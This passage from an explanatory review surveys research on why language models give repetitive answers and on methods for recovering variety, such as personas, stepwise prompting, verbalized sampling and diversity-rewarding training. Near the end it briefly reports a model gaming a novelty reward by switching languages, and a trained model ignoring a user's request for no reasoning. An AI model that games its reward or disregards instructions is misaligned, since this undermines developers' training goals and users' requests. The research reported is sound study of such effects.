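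The implausible examples also had some effect. With the food metaphors in the data, the average share of the most common image fell from 39% to 32%. When the researchers trained all the weights, the share of nostalgia metaphors that used a photograph fell from 79% to 32%. Unusual examples may therefore make a model repeat its most common answers less often, even when it doesn't copy the examples.

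The experiments suggest that a small amount of training easily brings out existing preferences. But they used one small model, one kind of request and five topics, and each run targeted individual examples, so they cannot show what happens when a developer changes the overall character of millions of examples.

### Looking for favourites in base models

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. They drew 100 metaphors per topic from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, using three kinds of prompt. The basic prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", with the topic changed each time. Another listed three well-known metaphors first. The last added "Sure! Happy to help." before the basic prompt to imitate an assistant.

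With the basic prompt, the answers were varied and often messy, and Llama's images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The assistant's opening produced the most similar answers. With that opening, 87% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river, while 85% of OLMo's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. Answers on the other topics were less concentrated, and the most common image for nostalgia, for example, never exceeded 31%.

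So a few words in the prompt are enough to make a base model converge without post-training. Lake and colleagues (2025) had found something similar when they gave base models examples and hints about the content. The base models' answers were as similar to post-trained models' answers as the post-trained models' answers were to one another.

The prompts themselves may have caused some of the convergence, because three familiar metaphors suggest that another familiar one should follow. When Fortier and colleagues used less conventional examples, only 27% of the answers used the river, and 71% used neither the river nor the thief. Training text may also have contributed. Text collected from the web in recent years includes chatbots' answers, so a base model may have learned some of its favourites, such as "Sure! Happy to help.", from the output of post-trained models. Fortier and colleagues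 raise a version of this possibility for Qwen3, which needed less guidance than the other two models before it converged. They did not examine the models' training text directly, and in a preliminary check, an image's frequency there did not by itself predict whether it would dominate.

### Revealing and amplifying as successive steps

The two main accounts are largely compatible. Typicality bias raises the starting model's probabilities to a power, which has little effect unless some answers are already more likely than others. Fortier and colleagues describe where those differences come from, and Zhang and colleagues describe one way that training enlarges them. Pre-training produces many candidates for the most likely answer, the assistant format selects some of them, and training on example answers and preferences then increases their probability relative to other answers. How much each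 step adds depends on the data, as the different paths of Think and Instruct show.

Amplification cannot fully explain the convergence, though, because a model's favourites sometimes change during training. With the assistant's opening, the OLMo base model mostly called time a thief, but the sample answers Fortier and colleagues print from its post-trained versions all call time a river. If training only raised the base model's probabilities to a power, "thief" would have remained more likely than "river". Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models have several sets of favourites, and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones. The example answers used in training could also have taught OLMo to call time a river.

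The papers differ on how much can be done about the problem. Fortier and colleagues doubt that measures taken after post-training will be enough, and Karouzos and colleagues say that changing how the model is used cannot solve it alone. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful because they recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity on poems by prompting for several answers with their probabilities. These positions are compatible if post-training makes the less common answers unlikely without erasing them.

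### Whether people also favour the river

None of these experiments measures how often people choose the river, and base models are an imperfect substitute for that human baseline. They learn from what people have written, but how often the river appears in their answers depends so much on the prompt that no single figure can represent people's preference.

Like the number 7, the river may be a human favourite that base models share and post-training exaggerates. If people used the river twice as often as its only rival, squaring that ratio would give four to one, or 80% of answers, close to the 80.5% that Schaeffer and colleagues counted. But people might also choose the river 80% of the time, in which case the models would just be reproducing a human habit.

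## Getting more variety from one model

A model can still produce less common answers, and users can try to get more of them without retraining it. The table lists the main methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the kind of sameness each one changes.

| Method | Cost | Variety within a session | Variety between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature or min-p | One setting, where the provider offers it | Little change | Little change |
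| Rewording the prompt | A sentence | Little change | Wider spread of embeddings, no clear gain in ideas |
| Asking for several answers with probabilities | A sentence and longer output | Several ideas instead of one | The same list may return |
| Stepwise prompting | A paragraph and longer output | Clear gain | Small gain at best |
| A different persona for each session | A list of personas and many sessions | Some loss | Large gain |
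| Many more samples | Time to read them | No change | Rarer ideas appear slowly |
| Teams of model instances | Many model calls per idea | Not measured | Not measured |

### Temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature adds little variety. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o invent products for college students at several temperatures. The average cosine similarity between its ideas was 0.382 at a temperature of zero and 0.321 at the usual default of 1.0, compared with 0.227 for students' ideas. The increase to 1.0 therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap with the students. Above 1.0, the output often became nonsensical. Deng and colleagues also saw little gain from a temperature of 1.5.

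Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. The decoder draws only from tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the earlier example, "mat" had a probability of 0.50 and "kite" 0.05, so a min-p of 0.2 puts the cutoff at 0.10 and removes "kite". The cutoff rises when one token is much more likely than the rest and falls when the probability is spread over many tokens. Min-p only removes options, so any added variety has to come from the higher temperature.

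When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p on their open-ended queries, 81% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt still had a similarity above 0.7. They concluded that more general remedies were needed in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reject that inference for three reasons:

- The failure of one sampling method is no evidence about other methods, such as changing the prompt.
- Jiang and colleagues did not show that any change to training makes answers more varied.
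- Min-p may never have increased diversity in the first place, so its failure here would be no surprise.

The third reason is the most contested. It relies on an earlier reanalysis, led by Schaeffer, of human ratings collected by min-p's developers. Schaeffer's team found that the developers had left out a third of the scores and that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. The developers ran a second human evaluation and interpreted it as supporting min-p, but Schaeffer's team disputes that too.

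The other two reasons hold regardless of who is right about min-p. But Jiang and colleagues also wanted a remedy that requires no effort from users, which is reasonable. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that a provider could reword prompts without involving users. That would help only if rewording produces new ideas.

### Rewording the prompt

To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor about a topic. They chose the wordings in advance, expecting all five to increase diversity:

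- Ask for a "creative" metaphor.
- Ask for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés.
- Ask for inspiration from an unexpected domain.
- Tell the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery.
- Tell the model to consider what most language models would write, then take a different approach.

Fifteen models answered each version 50 times on each of 12 topics. The researchers measured the spread of the answers with effective rank, which applies the formula for the effective number of ideas to directions in the embedding space. If answers vary equally in ten independent directions and in no others, their effective rank is 10.

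The poet prompt had the largest effect. It raised the average effective rank within a single model from 17.4 to 28.9, and that of all 15 models' pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers cannot explain this increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

The number of ideas changed much less. For each topic and prompt wording, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in 100 answers drawn from all 15 models. The effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt, 3.99 with the poet prompt and 3.97 with the instruction to avoid what other models would write. Neither increase was statistically significant.

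This is only weak evidence that the rewordings produced new wording for old ideas, because the count had little room to rise. It included only ideas that appeared in at least ten of the 100 answers. The share of unclassifiable answers also grew, from 20% with the plain prompt to between 39% and 45% with the strongest rewordings. The remaining 55 to 61 answers could contain at most five or six ideas that met the threshold. Some of the unclassifiable answers may have contained the rare ideas that a user wants, and others may just have been obscure.

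There is better evidence that rewording makes the most common idea less frequent. Its share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. Nobody rated the quality of the resulting answers, so it is not known whether rewording made them worse.

Rewording the prompt added even less variety to product ideas in an early comparison. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, tried 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for products for college students. Each session produced 100 ideas, so the results describe variety within a session.

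| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students' ideas, for comparison | 0.243 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| Answer as Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| Offer of a tip | 0.374 |
| Threat to turn the model off | 0.375 |
| Plain prompt | 0.377 |
| Answer as a boring person | 0.383 |
| Article on brainstorming included | 0.387 |
| Information on how similar earlier ideas were | 0.432 |

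The Steve Jobs and boring person prompts gave almost the same result. The prompt with information about similarity addressed the problem most directly, but it gave the most similar ideas.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model for several answers at once, such as five metaphors about time, and a probability for each. The user can keep the whole list or pick one answer at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

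The method follows from the account of typicality bias. The most typical reply to a prompt for one metaphor is the river, but if the prompt asks for a range of metaphors with probabilities, the most typical reply is a list in which the river is only one entry. This second kind of prompt recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity on poems.

The model writes the stated probabilities as text, and they may not match the ones used in decoding, so they are best treated as a rough ranking. A user can also ask only for answers with a stated probability below, say, 10%. This should exclude the river, but a second session may still return the same five metaphors.

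### Drafting short titles first

Stepwise prompting, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, has the model list ideas as short titles, revise the titles to make them bolder and more different from one another, and then expand each into a full description.

This was by far the most successful of the 35 approaches that Meincke and colleagues tried. Its ideas had an average similarity of 0.255, close to the students' 0.243. The comparison with the other approaches somewhat overstates its advantage, because the stepwise prompt ran on a newer version of GPT-4 than most of them. When the stepwise and plain prompts both ran on the newer version, the stepwise prompt still gave more varied ideas, but its advantage disappeared after about 750 ideas. The researchers also dropped the roughly 15% of runs in which the model left its titles unrevised, so a user who doesn't check for this would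 see a smaller benefit.

The gain was also much smaller on a later model, GPT-4o, where Terwiesch and colleagues found that stepwise prompting reduced similarity only from 0.321 to 0.302.

Category counts show a larger effect. Deng and colleagues compared 83 sessions that used a stepwise prompt for fitness products with 83 ordinary sessions. The number of combinations of context, need and form rose from 85 to 152, and each additional idea in a session added 1.35 new categories instead of 1.02. The variety of first ideas hardly changed, however. The first ideas from ten sessions covered 9.3 categories with the stepwise prompt and 8.7 without it, compared with 14.3 for people. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stepwise prompt made the first ideas less varied. The prompt therefore mainly increases variety within a session.

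Two parts of the procedure could explain the gain. Short titles give the model less earlier text to imitate, and the revision step includes an instruction to make the ideas more different from one another. In a follow-up test that helps separate these explanations, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten finished ideas from each ordinary session and asked only for bolder, more distinct versions. This raised the number of combinations from 85 to 103, far short of 152. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from planning all ten ideas as short titles before adding details.

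People did not benefit from the same procedure. A new group of 83 people first entered ten short summaries and then revised them to be more distinct. They covered 184 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people who had entered full ideas one at a time. Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to abandon a line of thought when told to. Paid participants also have little reason to rework ideas they have already typed, so the result may reflect a lack of effort as much as difficulty changing direction.

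### A different persona for each session

A model's fresh sessions all start from the same probabilities, so one way to get more variety is to start each session with different text. Deng and colleagues gave each of 99 GPT-4o sessions its own persona, drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented identities. The personas included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, an award-winning ink chemist and a college student who enjoys Zumba. Most had nothing to do with fitness. Together, the sessions covered 208 combinations, as many as 99 people did and more than twice the 89 that GPT-4o covered without personas.

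In another 99 sessions, the personas were well-known figures from the fitness business, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon. These sessions covered only 164 combinations, even though the personas sound more creative. Deng and colleagues suggest that the names often occur together in the training text and so lead the model to similar ideas.

Personas also narrow the range of ideas within each session, for the same reason that they vary the starting points. The model computes every probability from text that includes the persona, so 99 different personas lead to 99 different sets of probabilities for the first idea. But the chemist's description is still in that text when the model writes the second idea and the tenth, so the ideas keep returning to the same concerns. With ordinary personas, each additional idea added 0.88 new categories, compared with 1.02 without them.

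Stepwise prompting can offset this loss. The table compares ten ideas from each of 83 people or sessions per condition. The rates in the last column come from all available sessions.

| Condition | Combinations | New categories per additional idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 1.02 |
| People, stepwise | 184 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, stepwise | 152 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 0.88 |
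| GPT-4o, ordinary personas and stepwise | 240 | 1.07 |

With both methods combined, the model covered 22% more combinations than people did. The combined prompt also gave the model extra guidance, telling it to consider what the persona would value and how the persona would adapt each idea. As in the ordinary sessions, revising finished ideas added much less variety, raising the count for personas only from 190 to 203.

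Using personas and stepwise prompting together also worked on newer models, whose answers varied less without them. The first ideas from ten plain sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2 categories on average. The minimum is three, since every idea has a context, a need and a form, so the sessions were starting with nearly the same product. Using both methods raised the total for 99 sessions from 68 combinations to 263. The choice of persona mattered less on this model. Ordinary people led to 198 combinations and fitness founders to 172, and the first ideas were about equally varied with either group.

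Deng and colleagues did not measure the quality of these ideas. A persona or an instruction to be bolder could make a pool more varied by adding products that nobody would buy.

Personas do not always add variety. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of circular-economy businesses and found that random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike. When the model generated the ideas independently, personas raised similarity from 0.58 to 0.64 for problems and from 0.60 to 0.68 for solutions. Personas also raised similarity when a person asked for a different idea after each one. The researchers do not explain why, so it makes sense to check the effect of personas on the task at hand.

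### Constraints, other people's problems and bolder ideas

In their own experiment with student products, Terwiesch and colleagues found that personas did help. They had GPT-4o generate 100 ideas in each of 20 sessions, and gave each session a different persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. In other sets of 20 sessions, they gave each session a different design constraint, such as a product that must fold flat to fit in an envelope, or a different Shakespeare sonnet. They compared 100 randomly chosen ideas from each set with the results of several other methods.

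| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students' ideas, for comparison | 0.227 |
| Different persona per session | 0.243 |
| Problems from students, solutions from the model | 0.261 |
| Different constraint per session | 0.265 |
| Stepwise prompting | 0.302 |
| Different sonnet per session | 0.314 |
| Plain prompt | 0.321 |
| Each idea made bolder, twice | 0.425 |
| One idea per session, plain prompt | 0.548 |

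Both the sonnets and the personas changed the text at the start of each session, but the sonnets had little effect. Varied text seems to help only when it is relevant to the task.

Making a prompt stranger increases variety only up to a point. Terwiesch and colleagues tried five levels of eccentricity for both personas and constraints. Personas of students from varied backgrounds produced more varied ideas than either near-identical business students or time travellers and sentient clouds. The best constraints were extreme but physically possible, such as working at the summit of Mount Everest, and they reduced similarity to 0.24. Impossible demands, such as a product made of solidified moonlight, were less effective. The most eccentric prompts moved the ideas away from the students' ideas, but the new ideas clustered elsewhere.

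Asking the model to make each idea bolder made the ideas more alike. Many of the revised products were given the same supposedly novel features, particularly scents. A model that revises one idea in isolation can make the same "bold" choice every time. The stepwise prompt also calls for boldness, but it tells the model to make the whole set more different, and the model has all the titles available as it revises them.

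People can also supply the starting points. In one condition, the model read a student's idea and proposed ten other solutions to the same problem, and the researchers picked one at random. This method uses the different problems that people notice, but it costs more than a list of personas and was slightly less effective in this study.

Average similarity is a poor guide to repetition between sessions. If all 20 sessions returned the same 100 ideas, about 36 of the 100 ideas in the random sample would be repeats. But only about one pair in a hundred would match, so the average similarity would rise by less than 0.01. The combination counts from Deng and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence that personas reduce this kind of repetition.

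### Generating ten times as many ideas

Ideas from a model cost almost nothing, so a company could accept the repetition and generate more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues tested how well larger pools of GPT-4o ideas covered 200 student ideas. They measured the cosine distance from each student idea to the closest idea in the pool. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

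The researchers describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems too generous. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of about 0.52. Meincke and colleagues give examples of similarity scores from the same embedding model. A wristband that charges a phone and a belt with storage pockets scored 0.55, while two nearly identical seat cushions scored 0.74. So even with 1,000 ideas to choose from, the closest match to a typical student idea was usually a different product. (Differences in style between students and the model lower these scores, so the true coverage is probably somewhat better.)

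The average distance also fell slowly. If each tenfold increase in the number of ideas reduced it by the same amount, it would take more than a million ideas to reach the similarity of the two cushions. Coverage was still rising at 1,000 ideas, but someone would have to read or sort all the extra ones. Changing the starting points is probably a better use of the first few hundred samples.

### Teams of model instances

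The most elaborate option is to run several copies of a model and have them discuss their ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of three or six copies with human teams of the same sizes. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste and keeping employees from leaving. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing their source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

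The model teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151. Single models already scored between 0.253 and 0.306, so most of that advantage did not come from teamwork. For OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, the best of several team arrangements scored 0.345 and one copy scored 0.306. Because that arrangement was picked for its high score, its advantage may be partly luck.

The form of discussion mattered most for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers. Its teams scored 0.212 without discussion, less than a single copy's 0.253. They scored 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. Teams of six did no better than teams of three.

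Hu and colleagues also measured how personas affect quality. Giving each member of a GPT-4.1 team a different persona barely changed the creativity score, which was 0.267 with personas and 0.269 without. Novelty fell from 0.541 to 0.480, and usefulness rose from 0.534 to 0.585. Adding personas for variety may therefore make individual ideas more practical but less surprising, although the effect could differ when each persona works alone.

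The raters scored ideas one at a time, so these results show that discussion can improve an idea, but not that a hundred teams would produce a hundred different ideas. The products that all acquired scents are a reason to check whether they would, since repeated refinement can also make separate ideas more alike.

### A procedure and the signs that it has failed

For someone who needs a varied pool from one model, the evidence favours personas or constraints to separate the sessions and stepwise prompting to widen each one:

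1. Run the plain prompt in about 50 fresh sessions. Label the first idea in each, and record how many different ideas there are and how common the top one is.
2. Write a list of starting points that bear on the task. For a fitness brand, Deng and colleagues suggest a mother returning to exercise after giving birth, a physical therapist, someone in the countryside without a gym and a competitive powerlifter. Difficult but possible constraints and real customers' complaints can go on the same list.
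3. Give each session one starting point. Ask for ten short titles, then a revision in which no two titles share the same need and solution, and only then full descriptions.
4. Compare the sessions' first ideas with one another. If two starting points lead to the same idea, replace one of them.
5. Compare the new pool with an equally large pool from the plain prompt. Count the ideas in each, and have someone rate their quality without knowing which prompt produced them.
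6. Add sessions only while they keep bringing in ideas that the pool lacks.

Several signs suggest that the extra variety is not real or not useful:

- The embeddings spread out but the number of labelled ideas stays the same, which usually means new wording for old ideas.
- The persona appears in the description but not in the product. A smart jump rope for nurses and a smart jump rope for chemists are still one idea.
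- The final titles match the first drafts, so the model has skipped the revision.
- A new favourite has replaced the old one, and the top idea's share is as high as before.
- The quality ratings fall, or the person labelling the ideas can no longer tell what many of them are.

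## Choosing, combining and training models for variety

Someone who still gets the same ideas after changing the prompt might switch to a newer model, add one from a second company, or hope that developers start training models for variety. Studies of newer models seem to contradict one another, largely because they measure different kinds of sameness.

### Newer models and product ideas

In Study 3a, Terwiesch and colleagues compared nine models' product ideas for college students. For all but GPT-4, they generated 2,000 ideas in batches of 100 and measured a random 100 of them.

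| Model | Released | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Students' ideas, for comparison | – | 0.227 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.415 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.318 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.321 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.248 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.505 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.248 |

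The researchers conclude that models are getting better at producing varied ideas, though none matched the students. The trend starts from GPT-4 and is weak without it. The researchers reused GPT-4's ideas from Study 2a, which came from a continuing session, so the procedure may explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and later models. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well as GPT-4o, which came out 14 months later, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, repeatedly suggested desk organizers.

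Deng and colleagues were more pessimistic after repeating their fitness study on two models from 2026. They write that knowledge partitioning is declining as models advance.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in ten first ideas | 14.3 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Combinations in all sessions | 208 | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| New categories per additional idea | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

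GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions start much closer together than GPT-4o's, but Gemini's start slightly further apart. Gemini still covers the fewest combinations, partly because its sessions add new categories more slowly. The evidence that sessions start closer together therefore comes only from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers ran at low reasoning effort. They suggest that training for reliability may have narrowed its range, but they did not test this.

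The two studies used different products and models, but the choice of measure probably matters most. Average similarity depends mostly on how broad a model's lists are. Repeats between sessions barely affect it, but they show up when the first idea from each session is compared. A newer model could therefore write a broader list and still start every session with the same product.

The choice of measure can even reverse the result for the same set of ideas. Deng and colleagues also scored their ideas with two embedding measures. The share of distinct concepts fell from 47.8% for GPT-4o to 36.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other measure, based on each idea's similarity to the average of the rest, rose from 6.9 to 7.6, indicating slightly more variety. For large pools, this measure gives nearly the same ranking as average pairwise similarity, which Terwiesch and colleagues used. GPT-5.6 Sol might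 well have scored as more varied than GPT-4o under their method.

### Factual answers have become more varied

The trend in factual variety is more encouraging. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. It used 200 prompts for each topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. A language model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and a second program grouped claims that implied each other. The study then calculated the effective number of claims with the same formula used for the effective number of ideas.

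To compare models fairly, they trimmed each set of claims until all the sets captured about the same proportion of what their model would produce on the topic. Taking equal numbers of claims would make a repetitive model look more varied than it is compared with the others, because a small sample already contains most of what it would produce.

The effective number rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families but not in Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest of any model, at 2,621, but the figure for up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic was 18.7% higher, at 3,110. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes the best model as 18.7% less varied than Google, but 2,621 is about 16% below 3,110.) The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers could not sample the web pages as completely as the models.

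Models gave more varied claims when they had search results to draw on, with an average effective number of about 1,600, compared with about 940 without them. Larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues suspect is because larger models memorise more. Smaller models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, as false claims count toward variety too. The study did not check accuracy, so the rise in variety over time is an improvement only if the additional claims are mostly correct.

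### Models from different companies are growing more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, instead compared answers between models. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind* once and listed unusual uses for ten objects. They grouped the models into nine release periods and, within each period, measured the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models.

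The average distance for unusual uses fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest, but for the open-ended queries it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The slope was negative in all 1,000 random selections of a model to represent each company, so the direction did not depend on which models were chosen.

The larger decline comes from only ten prompts, and the researchers turned each full list of uses into a single embedding. If newer models format their lists more alike or write them at more similar lengths, the distance between embeddings would shrink even if the ideas did not change. The gap Wenger and Kenett found between people and models halved when they compared only one-word answers, so form could matter a good deal here too. Patel and colleagues also suggest that models are becoming less creative, which goes beyond their data. They had one answer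 per model, so they could not tell whether any model had begun to repeat itself.

Their result is compatible with factual claims becoming more varied, because each model may use more of what it has learned while models from different companies learn much the same things.

### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem of form by asking for single words. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each in fresh sessions, and counted exact matches. He collected answers to some of the prompts from the first 44 models in July 2026, and the rest of the data in September and October.

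The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. When the prompt was only "Pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak still made up 95% of the tree answers when Parikh removed the instruction to use one word, so that instruction did not cause the agreement.

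Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain the favourites either. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables named. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of the total, but it actually averaged 63%.

Parikh scores each model by how unexpected its answers are, given those of all the other models. If an answer makes up a share *p* of the others' answers, it scores

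−log₂ *p*

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and 2 bits if a quarter do. He adds one to every count so that an answer no other model gave still gets a finite score. The table shows the average score for some of the models, and roughly how many different answers each gave in eight tries.

| Model | Score in bits | Different answers in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
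| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.94 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.63 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol repeats itself slightly more than GPT-4o, which fits what Deng and colleagues found, yet its answers are less like those of other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows both traits more strongly, giving unusual answers but much the same ones each time. Someone choosing a model for variety needs to know whether they want answers that differ from each other or from those of other models.

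The country a model came from made little difference to how varied its answers were. Models from the leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese labs 1.59. Small open models averaged 2.33, and models that hobbyists or small teams had tuned for personality averaged 2.50. A high score doesn't guarantee good answers, though. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, sometimes gave answers outside the category, such as naming a barometer as a type of weather.

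There is also no general trend over time. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tend to be closer to the consensus, while several fifth-generation Claude models moved away from it. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the overall decline was no longer statistically significant.

Turning reasoning off did make a difference, raising the average score from 1.54 to 2.10 bits across 25 models that allow it. Karouzos and colleagues found that skipping reasoning did not make OLMo's answers more varied, but they compared a model's answers with one another, whereas Parikh compares them with other models' answers.

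### What a second vendor adds

Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The pooled ideas had an average similarity of 0.237, not significantly different from 0.227 for the students' ideas. The researchers recommend pooling ideas from different models as an easy way to restore variety.

How much a company gains from pooling models depends on which one it already uses. Users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 would go from 0.318 to 0.237, while users of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.244 alone, would gain almost nothing. Pooling also protects a company that has unknowingly picked a model as repetitive as o3-mini. But using different personas brought GPT-4o alone to 0.243, so a second subscription may be unnecessary.

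A short calculation shows why more vendors bring diminishing returns. Let *w* be the average similarity of two ideas from the same model and *b* that of two ideas from different models. If *k* models contribute equally to a large pool, one pair in *k* comes from a single model, so the pool's average similarity is

*w*/*k* + *b* × (1 − 1/*k*)

The four models have an average *w* of about 0.26 and the pool's average is 0.237, so *b* is about 0.23. Adding a second model typically lowers the average by half the difference between *w* and *b*, which is less than 0.02, and no number of similar models could bring it below 0.23. The average is also a poor guide to how often answers repeat.

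The census is better suited to counting repeats. For 14 categories with full human data, Parikh took each model's most frequent answer as its vote and compared the votes with people's first answers in a published survey. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Given these shares, two randomly chosen models would agree between about 56% (0.75²) and 75% of the time, and two randomly chosen people between about 12% (0.34²) and 34%. A second model is therefore much more likely to repeat the first model's answer than a second person is to repeat the first person's.

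The comparison is not exact because the human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could. A wider group of people would probably have varied more. The models varied more than the students in one category, countries, because 66% of the students named the United States and the models almost never did.

Knowledge partitioning gives the second person a different starting point, but a second model has usually learned from much of the same web text, and its developers have trained it toward similar goals. Even models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup, and Tesla 95% of the inventors named other than Edison. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

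He concludes that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". That describes one-word answers well but overstates how similar models are in open-ended work. Jiang and colleagues' 25 models were far from interchangeable on open-ended queries, and models can differ much more when proposing a product idea than when naming a tree.

### Rewarding variety during training

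Standard preference training does nothing to discourage repetition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, change the reward so that repetition has a cost. Their method, DARLING, repeats these steps during training:

1. The model writes eight answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each answer.
3. A classifier, trained on human judgements, decides which answers mean the same thing and groups them.
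4. Each answer gets a diversity score, the fraction of the other answers that differ from it.
5. The program multiplies quality by diversity and subtracts the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". The quality scores here are invented.

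| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Result with quality only | Result with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug pun | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Bug pun, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Different joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.025 | +0.175 |
| Weak joke | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.275 | −0.125 |

Training that rewards only quality favours the pun, while DARLING favours the good joke that appeared only once. DARLING still discourages the weak joke, even though it is different from the others.

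The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They counted the different answers the models gave on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, and measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred the models' answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | Different answers per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
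| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety in the smaller model and raised variety above its original level in the larger one. It also improved quality more than quality-only training did, perhaps because a model that keeps trying different answers finds better ones. On competition mathematics, DARLING raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 2 to 4 percentage points over quality-only training, and the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts by 8 to 10 points.

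The classifier is important, because when the researchers rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the 8B model gave only 3.59 different answers per prompt. On mathematics, it often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Leaving out one step of the usual procedure mattered just as much. That step divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small and noisy differences in quality. With the step included, DARLING produced only 3.35 different answers per prompt.

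One of the printed examples suggests that the training can also make a model ignore part of a request. A user asks for a single suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but adds several lines of reasons each time.

### Later methods, and whether anyone uses them

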